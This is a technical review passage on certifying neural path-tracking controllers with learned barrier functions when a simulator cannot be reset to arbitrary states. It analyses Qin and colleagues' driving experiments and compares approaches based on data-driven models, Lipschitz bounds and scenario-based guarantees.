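Qin and colleagues simulate a realistic car whose state includes its forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate (how fast it is turning), as well as distance and heading error. They found it hard to train a barrier function on all five variables, and the grid for checking it would have been very large, so they used only distance and heading error. But the simulator needs values for all five before it can take a step.

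They fill in the missing values from the nearest record:

1. Find the record whose distance and heading error are closest to those of the boundary state.
2. Take the full state from that record.
3. Replace its distance and heading error with those of the boundary state.
4. Simulate one step from the resulting state.

Suppose the small car has a lagging steering motor, so that its turning rate is a third state variable. The closest record to (1, 0) is at (0.95, 0.10), with the car turning right at 0.46 radians per second. The synthesised state combines this turning rate with the boundary position (1, 0). One simulated step gives a motion of (0, −2.3) and a Lie derivative of 2.3, compared with 1.9 from copying the recorded motion. Because the simulator computes the effect of the heading error, the synthesised state gives the correct value of 0 for e′, whereas the record gives 0.2. The remaining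 error comes only from the turning rate.

As with the false resets, no single turning rate is correct here, so B has no single Lie derivative at (1, 0). Qin and colleagues address this by observing that, where the distance and heading errors are large, the other variables "vary in a very small range". If so, the choice of record from which to take those variables hardly matters.

The observation comes from runs of the simulated car. In *Learning Barrier Certificates for Neural Path Tracking Control of Self Driving Vehicles*, Qin plots all three omitted variables against the car's distance and heading errors. The observation applies to one controller in one simulator, so anyone verifying another system has to test it again.

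She can start by collecting all records within a chosen distance of the boundary state and listing the range of each omitted variable. Whether a range counts as small depends on how strongly the variable affects the Lie derivative. At (1, 0), the small car's Lie derivative is five times the rate at which it is turning right. If the cars in nearby records are turning right at between 0.31 and 0.49 radians per second, the Lie derivative is between 1.55 and 2.45, and the assumption is harmless. But if one run arrives still turning left at 0.2 radians per second, the Lie derivative for that run is −1.

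A safer version of the method would build a synthesised state from each of the nearest 20 or so records and keep the lowest Lie derivative. Repeating the test with runs on other tracks and at other speeds would also help, because a narrow range based on five visits to the boundary is weak evidence, especially if all five came from the same bend.

Distant records can be particularly misleading here. For the boundary state (0, 1), the closest record in normal driving has a turning rate of almost zero. Combining that rate with a heading error of 11 degrees describes a car that points well away from the path and is barely turning back. The estimated Lie derivative is then −1.9, even farther from the true value of 6 than the −0.1 obtained by copying the recorded motion.

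### What replaces the reset in TORCS

The last step of this method puts the simulator into the synthesised state, which requires an arbitrary reset. Qin and colleagues could do this with the simulated five-variable car because they could set it to any state. They also used a two-variable barrier function in TORCS, which accepts only a small range of starting states, and the paper doesn't explain how they carried out this step there.

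Qin and colleagues' code repository for the paper doesn't settle the question. It contains the parameters of the two simpler car models and a notice that the full code will be released later. The abstract of Qin's UC San Diego thesis, *Learning Safety Certificates for Neural Controllers*, describes TORCS as a black-box simulator but doesn't mention resets. Qin's extended version of the paper has sections on barrier functions with missing variables and on estimating the range of the motion near samples, where an answer would most naturally appear.

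The simplest substitute would be to copy the motion of the nearest record. This gives a usable estimate at the centre of a grid cell if the record is close, but it can fail when the verifier estimates the Jacobian, because two of the states she has to compare may share the same nearest record and so be assigned the same motion.

For example, a cell around (1, 0) might have a spacing of 0.05, with records at (0.9, 0) and (1.11, 0). The points (1, 0) and (1, 0.05) are both closest to (0.9, 0), so the motion appears not to depend on b, when b′ actually falls by 4 for each unit of b. The point (1.05, 0) is closest to (1.11, 0). Dividing the difference between the two records by 0.05 gives a slope of −8.4 for b′ with respect to e, but the true slope is −2.

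An apparent slope of zero is the more dangerous mistake because it leads the verifier to underestimate the range of motion over the cell, so a cell that should fail could pass. Without resets, the verifier should therefore skip the Jacobian and bound the motion over the cell using a Lipschitz constant and the distance from the recorded state to the cell's farthest corner.

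## Results for a neural driving controller in three simulators

Qin and colleagues applied the cell check and the nearest-neighbour method to neural controllers that drive a simulated car around a track. Two of their three simulators can start from any state, but the third, TORCS, cannot. Their results therefore come closer than any others in print to measuring what is lost when a simulator cannot be reset to arbitrary states.

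### Almost-barrier functions

None of their barrier functions passed the check everywhere on the boundary, so they used a weaker definition. An almost-barrier function, or ε-barrier function, is non-negative on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, as usual, but its Lie derivative must be positive on all but at most a fraction ε of the boundary's area. (With two state variables the boundary is a curve, so "area" means length.) The certified fraction is 1 − ε, the share of the boundary where the check found that the condition holds.

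Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such a function no longer implies safety, because the car may cross the boundary in the "leaking" part. They still find it useful because the check locates that part, so engineers can keep the car away from it or build a monitor that calls a human driver before the car gets there.

### Training the controller and the barrier function

They trained each controller with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarding it for reaching the goal and penalizing distance and heading errors. Once the car could finish its laps without leaving the path, they ran it from random positions near the middle of the path and labelled every state it visited as safe.

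They also needed unsafe states, which a good controller doesn't supply. They generated these by a vote:

1. Draw candidate states uniformly from the state space.
2. Find each candidate's k nearest neighbours among the safe states, the unsafe states found so far and the other candidates.
3. Discard the candidate if most of its neighbours are safe.
4. Label the remaining candidates unsafe, and repeat until there are enough.

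The vote takes little compute and needs no simulation, but it counts a state as unsafe if the state is unlike those the controller visits, whether or not the car is in danger there. For example, the small car at (0.2, 0.4) is 20 centimetres to the left of the path and points about 5 degrees farther left. The controller easily brings it back from there. But in runs from the permitted starts, the car never points away from the path, so this state has few safe neighbours and the vote would probably label it unsafe.

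Training then penalized the barrier network for negative values on safe states, positive values on unsafe states, and a Lie derivative that is too low on safe states. The last penalty uses pairs of consecutive states from the recorded runs, so the simulator does not have to be reset to a chosen state until certification, which requires knowing the motion around every cell that the boundary may pass through.

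After each check, Qin and colleagues collected the boundary states with a negative Lie derivative, labelled them by the same kind of vote and retrained the barrier network. New safe labels move the boundary outwards, and new unsafe labels move it inwards. They stopped when new labels no longer reduced the violations. The retraining made a large difference. For one of the car models, more than half of the first boundary had failed the check.

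They assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz-continuous, the controller is already nearly safe, a neural network can represent the barrier, and the verifier can draw enough samples around the boundary. The sampling assumption is the doubtful one in TORCS.

### The certified fractions

The kinematic model treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels never slip sideways. The slip model adds sideways speed and yaw rate, and TORCS simulates a racing car in much more detail. In all three simulators, the training and evaluation tracks were separate and had no obstacles or other cars.

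| | Kinematic model | Slip model | TORCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | any | any | small range |
| Speed (m/s) | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Variables in the barrier function | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe and unsafe states, before retraining | 10,000 each | 20,000 each | 20,000 each |
| Grid cells | 742,500 | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| Retraining rounds | 50 | 440 | 587 |
| Average training time per round (seconds) | 61.5 | 51.2 | 45.05 |
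| Certified fraction | 99.05% | 86.4% | 91.14% |

The kinematic result is the easiest to interpret. The barrier function uses all three of the model's state variables, and the verifier can measure the motion at any state. Retraining took about 50 minutes in total for the kinematic model, more than six hours for the slip model and more than seven for TORCS, although the barrier functions for the last two have only two variables.

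Because those two barrier functions leave out the other variables, their certified fractions also depend on the values filled in from the nearest records.

### What the missing reset cost

Qin and colleagues' claim that the lack of arbitrary resets makes TORCS "much harder to certify" is plausible, but their results don't show it. TORCS scored almost five percentage points higher than the slip model, which had resets. But it needed a third more retraining rounds, which might be what they mean by harder.

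We can't tell, because the two experiments also differed in their cars, speeds, controllers and number of rounds. The car in the slip model may simply be difficult to control. Qin and colleagues' published code gives it a mass of 1,600 kilograms and a tyre stiffness of 20,000 newtons per radian at each axle. At 10 metres per second on a bend with a 50-metre radius, each axle has to slip sideways at an angle of about 4.6 degrees. Ordinary cars on dry roads have tyres several times stiffer and would slip correspondingly less.

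The gap is also small in absolute terms. If the grid is 150 by 150 cells, a simple closed curve passes through a few hundred cells, so five percentage points is perhaps a few dozen cells.

A better experiment would use the slip model twice, once with arbitrary resets and once with only the starting states that TORCS allows, and keep everything else the same. Since the slip model's equations are known, the experimenters could check both boundaries against the true motion. They would learn how much of the certified boundary is lost without arbitrary resets, and how many of the cells that passed should have failed.

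### Why 91% of a boundary is not a 91% chance of safety

Two versions of the small car show how far 91.14% can be from the chance that the car stays safe.

In the first version, a miscalibrated sensor makes the controller steer for a line 1.07 metres to the left of the path. The barrier function is the usual one, B = 1 − (e² + b² + eb). Its Lie derivative is still positive on about 91% of the ellipse, and the part where the car can leave is a single stretch on the left. But every run ends at (e, b) = (1.07, 0), which is outside the ellipse. A car that starts on the path, pointing along it, leaves the ellipse in less than two seconds.

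The second version uses the original controller with a slightly wrong barrier function, 1 − (e² + b² − 0.08eb). Its Lie derivative is −0.16e² − 0.32eb + 8.16b², which is negative near (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and positive on about 91% of the boundary. Runs from only about 0.1% of the states inside this boundary cross it, and they go less than a centimetre past it before returning.

The same certified fraction can therefore go with escape from every starting state or from almost none, because escape depends on how often runs reach the leak, which the fraction does not measure. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) makes this dependence explicit for a related problem. It certifies part of the input space of a small network that chooses a robot's actions, and a runtime shield checks the network's actions in the rest. The paper proves that the share of time spent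 in the uncertified part is at most that part's share of the input volume multiplied by the highest density with which the robot visits any input. The highest density is 1 if the robot visits all inputs equally. With 8.86% of the volume uncertified, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless once the highest density is above about 11.

A probability of safety must describe runs. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) samples whole runs to bound, with a stated confidence, how often a controller violates its safety constraints. Unlike a share of the boundary, this bound depends on how the experimenter draws the starting states.

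The certified fraction also does not measure the size of the safe set. If the small car's ellipse were a millimetre wide, it would be 100% certified but useless. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore reports both the share of supposedly safe starting states from which a simulated run leaves the permitted region and the share of the sampled state space that the barrier function marks as safe and simulation confirms. According to the paper, the second share is not comparable between different systems. The same caution applies to comparing 86.4% for one car with 91.14% for another.

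### How an estimated motion can inflate the figure

If the motion used in the cell check is an estimate from a recorded state, a cell can pass when it should fail.

In the second version of the small car, the true Lie derivative at (1, 0) is −0.16, so this state is part of the leak. The nearest record might be (0.95, −0.05), where the car has already begun to turn back and its motion is (−0.1, −1.7). The dot product of this motion with the gradient at (1, 0), which is (−2, 0.08), gives an estimate of 0.06, so the state seems to satisfy the condition. The error bound for this record is 0.68, so the true sign is uncertain, but a check that uses only the estimate would miss this.

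This kind of error is systematic because the tested controller turns the car back as soon as it can, so most of its records near the boundary show a car that is already returning. Copying the motion from those records makes the boundary look safer than it is.

Retraining can make the problem worse. Each round moves the boundary away from places where the estimated Lie derivative is negative, so over hundreds of rounds the boundary may settle where the estimates are too high instead of where the motion is actually inward. A verifier can test for this by measuring the motion at boundary states not used in training, which in TORCS would mean handovers near the boundary.

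There are errors in the other direction too, because interval arithmetic rejects some cells that contain no violation. The true certified fraction in TORCS could therefore be higher than 91.14%. The published numbers don't show which error is larger. The 91.14% is best read as the share of the boundary that passed the check with estimated motion, which is weaker than a proof.

### The comparison with two classical controllers

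Qin and colleagues also tested two established path-following methods. The Stanley controller uses a fixed formula to compute steering from the distance and heading errors. Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the car to plan a short stretch ahead, applies the start of the plan and plans again.

The paper compares the three controllers by starting each from random states inside the barrier trained for the neural controller, simulating several steps, and counting the runs that leave the barrier. The neural controller had the lowest escape rate in both the kinematic and the slip model. The paper shows these rates only in a chart and gives none for TORCS.

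This is a useful check on the barrier function for the neural controller, but it is little evidence of whether Stanley or MPC is safe. The barrier encloses the states that the neural controller tends to visit, and another controller can leave that region.

Suppose a second controller responds four times as strongly to the small car's distance from the path, so that b′ = −8e − 4b. The car starts at the boundary state (1, −1), one metre to the left of the path and pointing back towards it at about 11 degrees. The Lie derivative of the original B is −2 at this state, and the car immediately leaves the ellipse by turning more sharply towards the path, to about 15 degrees. It reaches the path in less than half a second, overshoots by 19 centimetres and settles. The test would count this run as unsafe, although the car was never more than a metre from the path.

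A fair comparison would define the unsafe states in advance, for example as everything beyond the edge of the road, and give each controller its own barrier function. Qin and colleagues show runs in the slip model where the classical controllers track the path less well than the neural one. Those runs are evidence of how the controllers performed in them, but the barrier function adds little to that evidence.

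The barrier was more useful for improving a controller. In a separate experiment, Qin and colleagues trained a controller with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. After 150 updates, they trained a barrier function and from then on started some practice runs from its boundary states. The controller then improved faster than with ordinary PPO. This again requires a simulator that can start from those states.

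### Replications and later work

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the three experiments. Doing so would be difficult without the training and verification code, which has not been released. The study's repository also has no forks.

Some of the same researchers have since worked on the leaks. Qin's list of publications includes a 2024 paper with Tonkens, Toofanian and others on patching, which takes a safety function that is only approximately correct and repairs the unsafe regions with a local reachability calculation. *SEEV* (2024), by Zhang, Qin, Gao and Clark, replaced the estimated check with an exact one for barrier networks made of ReLU units. Such a network is linear on each of many small pieces of the state space. Training limits the number of pieces along the boundary, which reduces the computation needed for the exact check, and uses any violations found to improve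 the network. Qin (2025), in *Learning-Based Certification for Learning-Based Control*, presents this as completing the loop between training and certification that began with work like the driving study. But an exact check of the Lie derivative needs the equations of motion, so it can't be applied directly to TORCS.

Yu and colleagues address the missing reset itself by learning a barrier function from a fixed set of recordings. They replace the vote with a stricter rule, under which a state counts as safe only if some action leads to a state that the barrier function rates as safe and that resembles the training data. They require this resemblance because the network's predictions are unreliable in regions the recordings don't cover. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots, and they state that they aimed for better control performance rather than a complete guarantee of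 safety.

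## Fitting a model of the dynamics to the recorded data

A verifier who doesn't have the equations of motion can fit a model to the recorded runs. She can evaluate this model at any state, including states where the car can't start, and use it with the tools that Vertovec and colleagues, among others, built for known equations.

But a proof about the model is not yet a proof about the car. To carry it over, she needs a bound η(x) on the difference between the model's motion f̂(x) and the car's true closed-loop motion at each boundary state x. The barrier condition holds for the car if

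∇B(x) · f̂(x) > |∇B(x)| · η(x)

at every boundary state.

The small car's barrier function tolerates some error in the model. The linear model predicts a Lie derivative of 2 at (1, 0). The gradient there has length 2.24, so the predicted motion can be off by up to 0.89 without changing the derivative's sign. The smallest such margin on the boundary is about 0.83.

Fitting f̂ is routine. The hard part is justifying η, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do it.

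### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as a random function whose values at nearby states are strongly correlated. Each measurement therefore narrows the range of plausible values at nearby states. At any state x, the process gives a mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and grows farther away.

Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, used this to let a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) learn its own dynamics without crashing. They had approximate equations and fitted Gaussian processes to the difference between these and the measured motion. In the barrier condition, they use the mean of this difference and then subtract, for each coordinate i,

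k · |∂B/∂xᵢ| · σᵢ(x).

Setting k to 2 gives 95.5% confidence and setting it to 3 gives 99.7%. The safe region then grows in a loop:

1. Start with a small region that a cautious barrier function certifies.
2. Find the state in this region where σ is largest.
3. Fly there, changing the planned actions only as much as the barrier condition requires.
4. Measure the motion and update the Gaussian processes.
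5. Enlarge the region as far as the narrower intervals allow, and repeat until it stops growing.

The simulated quadrotor weighed 1.4 times the value used in its equations and flew in an unknown steady wind. The loop lowered the barrier function's penalty on vertical speed from 6.3 to 0.6, which raised the permitted speed at the centre of the region from about 0.4 to 1.3 metres per second. The quadrotor never left the certified region.

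An interval of three standard deviations contains the true value with 99.7% probability for only one component of the motion at one state. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt claim the same probability for all states at once, but that would require wider intervals.

The intervals also depend on the length scale, the distance over which the function typically changes noticeably under the prior. Suppose the verifier of the small car models the error in b′ with a prior standard deviation of 1, and a noise-free record at (0.8, 0) shows no error. The standard deviation at (1, 0) is then 0.20 with a length scale of 1 and 0.80 with a length scale of 0.2. Subtracting three standard deviations from the predicted Lie derivative of 2 leaves 1.41 with the longer length scale and −0.39 with the shorter one. Whether the record settles the sign of the derivative therefore depends on a length scale that the verifier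 chose or fitted to data from elsewhere.

Choosing the model's inputs is a similar decision. The quadrotor's model worked much better in unexplored regions when it ignored position, probably because position had little effect on the dynamics in that simulation. But a car model that ignored position could not represent a change in the road surface near the edge.

### Neural models

An ordinary neural network gives a prediction without any error bound. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, add one with Lipschitz constants. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest record, α the network's largest error at any record, and K_f and K_φ the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and of the network. Between x and the record, the true motion changes by at most K_f·d and the network's prediction by at most K_φ·d,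 so the error at x is at most

(K_f + K_φ)·d + α.

They then ask a solver to prove the certificate's condition for the network with a margin that covers this error. (Their certificate proves stability, but the same margin works for a barrier function.)

This bound can be worse than having no model. For the small car, both constants are 4.83. Even if the model fits every record exactly, the nearest record must be within about 0.09 of (1, 0) to keep the error below 0.89, whereas the nearest-neighbour estimate determined the sign from a record 0.1 away. The formula allows the true motion and the model to change in opposite directions, so a good fit at the records does not slow the bound's growth away from them. Zhou and colleagues also assume that K_f is known, and they sample states and inputs uniformly over the whole region, which requires resetting the system to arbitrary states.

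Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, instead use the Lipschitz constant of the error, which is the difference between the true dynamics and the model. This constant is small when the model is good, and was about 0.12 in their two-variable example. They estimate it with the reverse Weibull fit described earlier, and they trust the model only within a certain distance of its training data, because the error may change faster beyond that distance.

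In their experiments, the two-variable system stayed within 0.2 of every plan that kept to the trusted region, but strayed from unrestricted plans by 8.7 on average and 15.2 at worst. For a simulated quadrotor, feedback tended to increase the deviations from unrestricted plans, because the controller computed its corrections from a model that was wrong outside the trusted region.

A common substitute for an error bound is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. CRABS, the method in Luo and Ma's *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2022), trains networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. It treats their predictions as the set of possible next states and requires the barrier function to be non-negative at all of them. The method starts from a safe controller, then repeatedly learns a barrier function, collects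 data inside the certified region, refits the networks and improves the controller.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks in which most of the high rewards lie close to the unsafe states. It had no safety violations during training. Four other reinforcement learning methods had many, with at least 80 unsafe runs even on the simple pendulum. A version of CRABS with a hand-made barrier function also had many violations, so learning the barrier function was important to the result.

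These counts are good evidence that the method explores carefully, but they don't prove that its barrier functions guarantee safety. Luo and Ma say they don't aim for a formal guarantee and call their set of predictions a heuristic. Networks trained on the same data can all make similar wrong predictions. The tasks had only two to four state variables, and in higher dimensions a sufficiently accurate model was harder to learn, even close to the data.

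Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) start with approximate equations for the dynamics and a conservative hand-made barrier function, and train networks to correct both. This leaves less to learn than fitting a complete model, but the learned corrections still need an error bound, as a complete model would.

### Models computed from a single run

If the verifier knows the form of the equations, she may not need an error bound at all. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* assumes that the next state is

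x⁺ = A·D(x),

where D(x) is a known list of terms, such as x₁, x₂ and sin²(x₁), and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. The list may contain terms that the system doesn't use, but it must contain every term that it does.

The verifier records one run. She puts the values of D at the successive states into the columns of a matrix 𝒟 and the states that followed into the columns of a matrix X₁, so that X₁ = A𝒟. If the rows of 𝒟 are linearly independent, some matrix Q satisfies 𝒟Q = I, so A = X₁Q. With noise-free data, this gives the exact dynamics at every state.

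For a system with two variables and six listed terms, a run of seven steps was enough to compute the model. The method then drew its 1,000 training states from that model, so it needed no further access to the system. A solver found a counterexample to the first candidate barrier function. The method retrained the candidate with 20 extra points near that counterexample, and the solver then found none.

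The barrier function in this example is 2-inductive. The paper puts low values on the safe side, so an ordinary barrier function must never rise from one step to the next. A k-inductive one may rise by up to ε in a step, as long as it is never higher than it was k steps earlier. Since it starts at or below zero, it can never exceed (k − 1)ε, and all unsafe states have values above that. The function the solver accepted would have failed the ordinary condition.

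This is the most complete method in this literature for working without resets, but it depends entirely on the list of terms. The independence test checks only whether the data from the run are enough to distinguish the listed terms, so it can't detect a missing one.

Noise can also cause larger errors than one would expect from the exact algebra. Suppose the small car's b′ contained a multiple of e³ and the data reached only 0.3 metres from the path. At that distance, e³ is 0.027, so an error of 0.01 in the measured b′ could change the fitted coefficient by 0.37, and the prediction at (1, 0) by the same amount.

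### Using a model only for its gradients

A model can also help to train a controller without entering the check at all. Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, propose this for black-box systems. (This is Zengyi Qin, not the Qin of the driving study.)

Training adjusts the controller to reduce violations of the barrier condition, so it needs to know how a small change in the action would change the next state. A black-box simulator gives the next state but not this derivative, whereas a fitted model gives the derivative but gets the next state slightly wrong. Sablas combines them:

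s̄ = s_model + (s_real − s_model),

where the training software treats the expression in brackets as a constant. The two model terms cancel, so the value of s̄ is exactly the real next state. But because the software ignores the bracket when it differentiates, the derivative comes from the model.

Suppose the small car's model underestimates the effect of steering by 20%. At (1, 0), turning right faster by 1 radian per second raises the Lie derivative by 5, but the model predicts an increase of 4. The training step is then a little too small, though in the right direction, and the measured violation is still correct.

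Qin, Sun and Fan trained controllers for a drone among 1,024 other drones and a ship among 32 other ships. Both controllers avoided nearly all of the danger that a controller without safety training encountered, and they needed about a tenth of the data that three reinforcement learning methods used. The drone's model was only a linear fit to 10,000 samples. When the researchers also computed the violations from the model, the controllers were less safe.

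Sablas works with runs from ordinary starting states, so it would suit a simulator like TORCS. But it measures violations only at the states those runs visit. Qin, Sun and Fan note that the barrier condition may fail at other states even if training removes every measured violation, so a verifier still has to check the boundary another way.

### Certificates that tolerate model error

The verifier can look for a certificate that tolerates more model error instead of improving the model. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) trains neural certificates for this purpose. The certificate is a function V that has low values on the safe side and must fall by a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches its goal. In the robust version, V must be that much lower at every state within δ of the predicted next state.

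If V has Lipschitz constant L and falls by at least ε at the predicted next state, then it also falls at the true next state whenever the prediction error δ is smaller than ε/L. A smaller L therefore allows a larger error, provided V still falls by ε. The verifier can compute an upper bound on L from the network's weights, so L doesn't have to be estimated from data, as the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics does.

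Penalizing a large L during training raised the certified error from 0.0015 to 0.0084 per step for a pendulum, and from 0.0094 to 0.0172 for a docking task. Wang, Wu and Singh also tested the controllers in simulation with errors chosen to do the most harm. With pendulum errors of up to 0.01, the ordinary controller succeeded in 39% of runs and the one trained with the penalty in 70%. A controller trained directly on harmful errors succeeded in 89%, but in the docking task the controller trained this way failed badly once the errors were larger than those in training.

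Random errors of up to 0.05 caused no failures in any of the controllers. But the model's real error may point in the worst direction at every step, so rerunning the model with added random noise is a weak test of whether a certificate would still hold under that error.

A single δ for all states is needlessly conservative for a fitted model, which is accurate near its data and inaccurate far from them. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) lets the bound on the disturbance vary with the state. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) trains with counterexamples to a robust condition, and it certified regions up to 78 times as large as those certified by a classical method. All of these methods take the size of the error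 as given, so anyone verifying a controller with a fitted model still has to justify it.

### A model that fits every record and is wrong

Suppose the road has a soft verge that begins 0.8 metres to the left of the path and pulls the car outwards. When e exceeds 0.8, the car's motion gains an extra term:

b′ = −2e − 4b + k(e − 0.8).

The verifier has driven the car out to 0.8 metres and recorded its motion at many distances and headings within that range. The old linear model fits all of these records exactly. If she sets some of them aside for testing, the model fits those exactly too.

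At (1, 0), the model predicts a Lie derivative of 2, but the true value is 2 − 0.2k, which is −1 for k = 15. The controller turns the car right at 0.4 radians per second, but the verge turns it left at 0.6. The car leaves the ellipse immediately and is 2 metres from the path in less than a second.

The following table shows what can be concluded about (1, 0) from these data with each method. The Gaussian process rows use only the record at (0.8, 0), as before, and more records would narrow the intervals.

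| Method | Lie derivative at (1, 0) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model without an error bound | 2 | passes |
| Single-run method, terms e and b | 2 | passes |
| Single-run method, with the verge term listed | no model | stops |
| Gaussian process, length scale 1 | 1.41 to 2.59 | passes |
| Gaussian process, length scale 0.2 | −0.39 to 4.39 | undecided |
| Nearest record, Lipschitz constant 4.83 | −0.56 to 3.76 | undecided |
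| Linear model with the bound of Zhou and colleagues, both constants 4.83 | −2.3 to 6.3 | undecided |

Only the last interval contains the true value of −1. The Lipschitz constant of 4.83 is too low here, since the verge raises the true one to about 13.6. The nearest-record method's assumption is therefore false, and the method avoids a false pass only because it does not extrapolate far.

The single-run method stops if the verifier lists the verge term, because that term is zero throughout the run, so the rows of 𝒟 are not independent. But she would list it only if she already suspected that something changes at 0.8 metres.

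Stating a limit on how fast the model's error can change beyond the data would have exposed the problem. Assume that only b′ can be wrong, since the equation for e′ is plain geometry. The error in b′ is zero at (0.8, 0), so if it changes by at most c per metre, the Lie derivative at (1, 0) is at least 2 − 0.2c. This bound is positive only if c is below 10. To certify (1, 0), the verifier therefore has to state that the error grows by less than 10 per metre between 0.8 and 1 metre from the path. An engineer who knows the road can dispute this assumption, which a perfect fit to the data does not reveal.

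Estimating c from the records would not help, because the error is zero at every record and so the estimate would be zero too. Knuth and colleagues therefore use their estimate only near the data.

### Validating a model when the test data also miss the boundary

Testing the model on randomly chosen records measures how well it interpolates between them. At the boundary it has to extrapolate, so the verifier should test extrapolation instead. She can fit the model to records within 0.6 metres of the path, test it on records between 0.6 and 0.8 metres away, and repeat with other cut-offs. If the error grows with distance from the training data, as it would if the tyres gradually lost grip, the model is not good enough for the boundary. The test can't detect errors on the verge, however, because no records come from there.

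She can also look for other models that fit the data equally well. Adding the verge term with any value of k leaves the fit unchanged, so the data don't constrain k. The range of Lie derivatives that these models predict at (1, 0) represents what she knows more fairly than the single value 2. To decide which terms to try, she needs to consider what could change outside the recorded region, such as the road surface, the tyres' grip or a limit on how fast the steering can turn.

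A few new records from states outside the old data are more useful than any reuse of the old records. She can collect them by a handover, and she should compare each one with the model's prediction before using it for fitting. At (0.85, 0), the model predicts b′ = −1.7, but the true value is −0.95, so she would see the error with the first record on the verge.

She should move outwards in small steps. At 0.85 metres, a car parallel to the path still turns back under the tested controller, but beyond about 0.92 metres it doesn't. With steps of 0.05 metres, she would find the verge while the car can still recover, whereas a single step from 0.8 to 1 metre would put it off the road.

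If she can't collect such records, she can again use a smaller safe set whose boundary lies within the data. The ellipse where B equals 0.52 reaches exactly 0.8 metres from the path, and the linear model is correct everywhere on it. The smallest Lie derivative there is about 0.81, so the condition holds with a margin. She still needs records all around this ellipse and an error bound for the gaps between them, but the proof no longer depends on the road beyond 0.8 metres from the path.

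## Guarantees that cover only the permitted starting states

A verifier who can't defend any assumption about the boundary can make a smaller claim. She starts the car many times from its permitted states, lets the controller drive, and bounds the chance that another run of the same kind will fail. This requires no barrier function, Lipschitz constant or model, only the resets the system already allows.

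First she has to define a run. For the small car, she might draw the starting position uniformly between 0.3 metres left and 0.3 metres right of the path, with the car parallel to it, and let the car drive for 20 seconds. The run fails if the car ever leaves the ellipse. Each run counts as one sample, even if its log contains 2,000 states, because all those states follow from a single random draw.

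### A thousand runs without a failure

Let p be the unknown chance that a run fails. As with random starts on the boundary, the chance that 1,000 independent runs all pass is

(1 − p)^1000.

For p = 0.3%, this probability is just under 5%, and it is smaller for larger p. So after 1,000 clean runs, the verifier can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.3%.

If all N runs are clean, the upper bound on the failure probability p is 1 − β^(1/N), where β is the accepted probability of being misled. This is never more than ln(1/β)/N, and since ln(20) is about 3, the 95% bound is roughly 3/N. If some runs fail, the bound is the largest p at which that many failures or fewer would occur with probability β. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the 95% bound to about 0.47%, and five raise it to about 1.05%.

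The soft verge in the previous example shows how this claim differs from a barrier proof. No run from the permitted starts reaches the verge, so all 1,000 runs pass and the bound of 0.3% is correct, even though B is not a valid barrier function for that road. But if a gust of wind later pushes the car onto the verge, the bound no longer applies.

More runs lower the bound but never bring it to zero. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, show why it takes so many more runs to establish that violations never happen than that they are rare. Suppose the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the severity of a run's violation changes by at most L per unit of distance between starts. If a fraction ε of the starts fail, they could form a smaller ball of radius ε^(1/n), with a violation of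 L·ε^(1/n) at its centre. For ε = 0.3%, that violation is 0.05L with two variables and 0.38L with six. Reducing the worst possible violation to γ takes on the order of (L/γ)ⁿ runs. This number grows exponentially with n, as it does when covering the boundary, and the calculation again requires a Lipschitz constant, L.

### Learning a certificate from complete runs

Counting failures gives a number but no barrier function. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural network V as a certificate and bound the chance that a new run violates it. They put low values on the safe side and impose three conditions:

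- V is at most zero at every starting state.
- V is positive at every unsafe state.
- In each of a run's T steps, V rises by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value at a starting state and its lowest value at an unsafe one.

V may therefore rise throughout a run, but it can't rise by the whole gap in T steps. The first two conditions don't involve the motion, so Rickard and colleagues check them on a dense set of points without running the system. They check the third along recorded runs. A run counts against the certificate if V rises too fast at any step, so one sample is again one complete run from a random start.

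The bound needs a correction because the network was trained on these runs, as with a barrier function fitted to sampled states. Here the correction depends on the size of the compression set, which is a group of runs that would have produced exactly the same network if it had been trained on them alone. The other runs did not affect the result, so they serve almost as fresh tests.

The procedure builds such a set during training. It mostly adjusts the network to reduce the worst violation among the runs already in the set. It adds a run only if that run's violation is at least as large and reducing it would require adjusting the network in a conflicting direction. If some violations remain at the end, the procedure discards the runs in the set and trains again on the rest, but the discarded runs still count as decisive.

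With k decisive runs out of N, the bound ε is, to a close approximation, the solution of

C(N, k) · ε^k · (1 − ε)^(N−k) · ε = β/(2N),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from N. The first three factors together are the chance of exactly k failures in N runs that each fail with probability ε. A decisive run therefore costs about as much as a failed test. For 1,000 runs and 99.999% confidence, the equation gives these bounds:

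| Decisive runs | Bound on the chance that a new run violates the certificate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 9.5% |

The equation does not include the size of the network or the number of state variables, so these matter only if they lead to more decisive runs.

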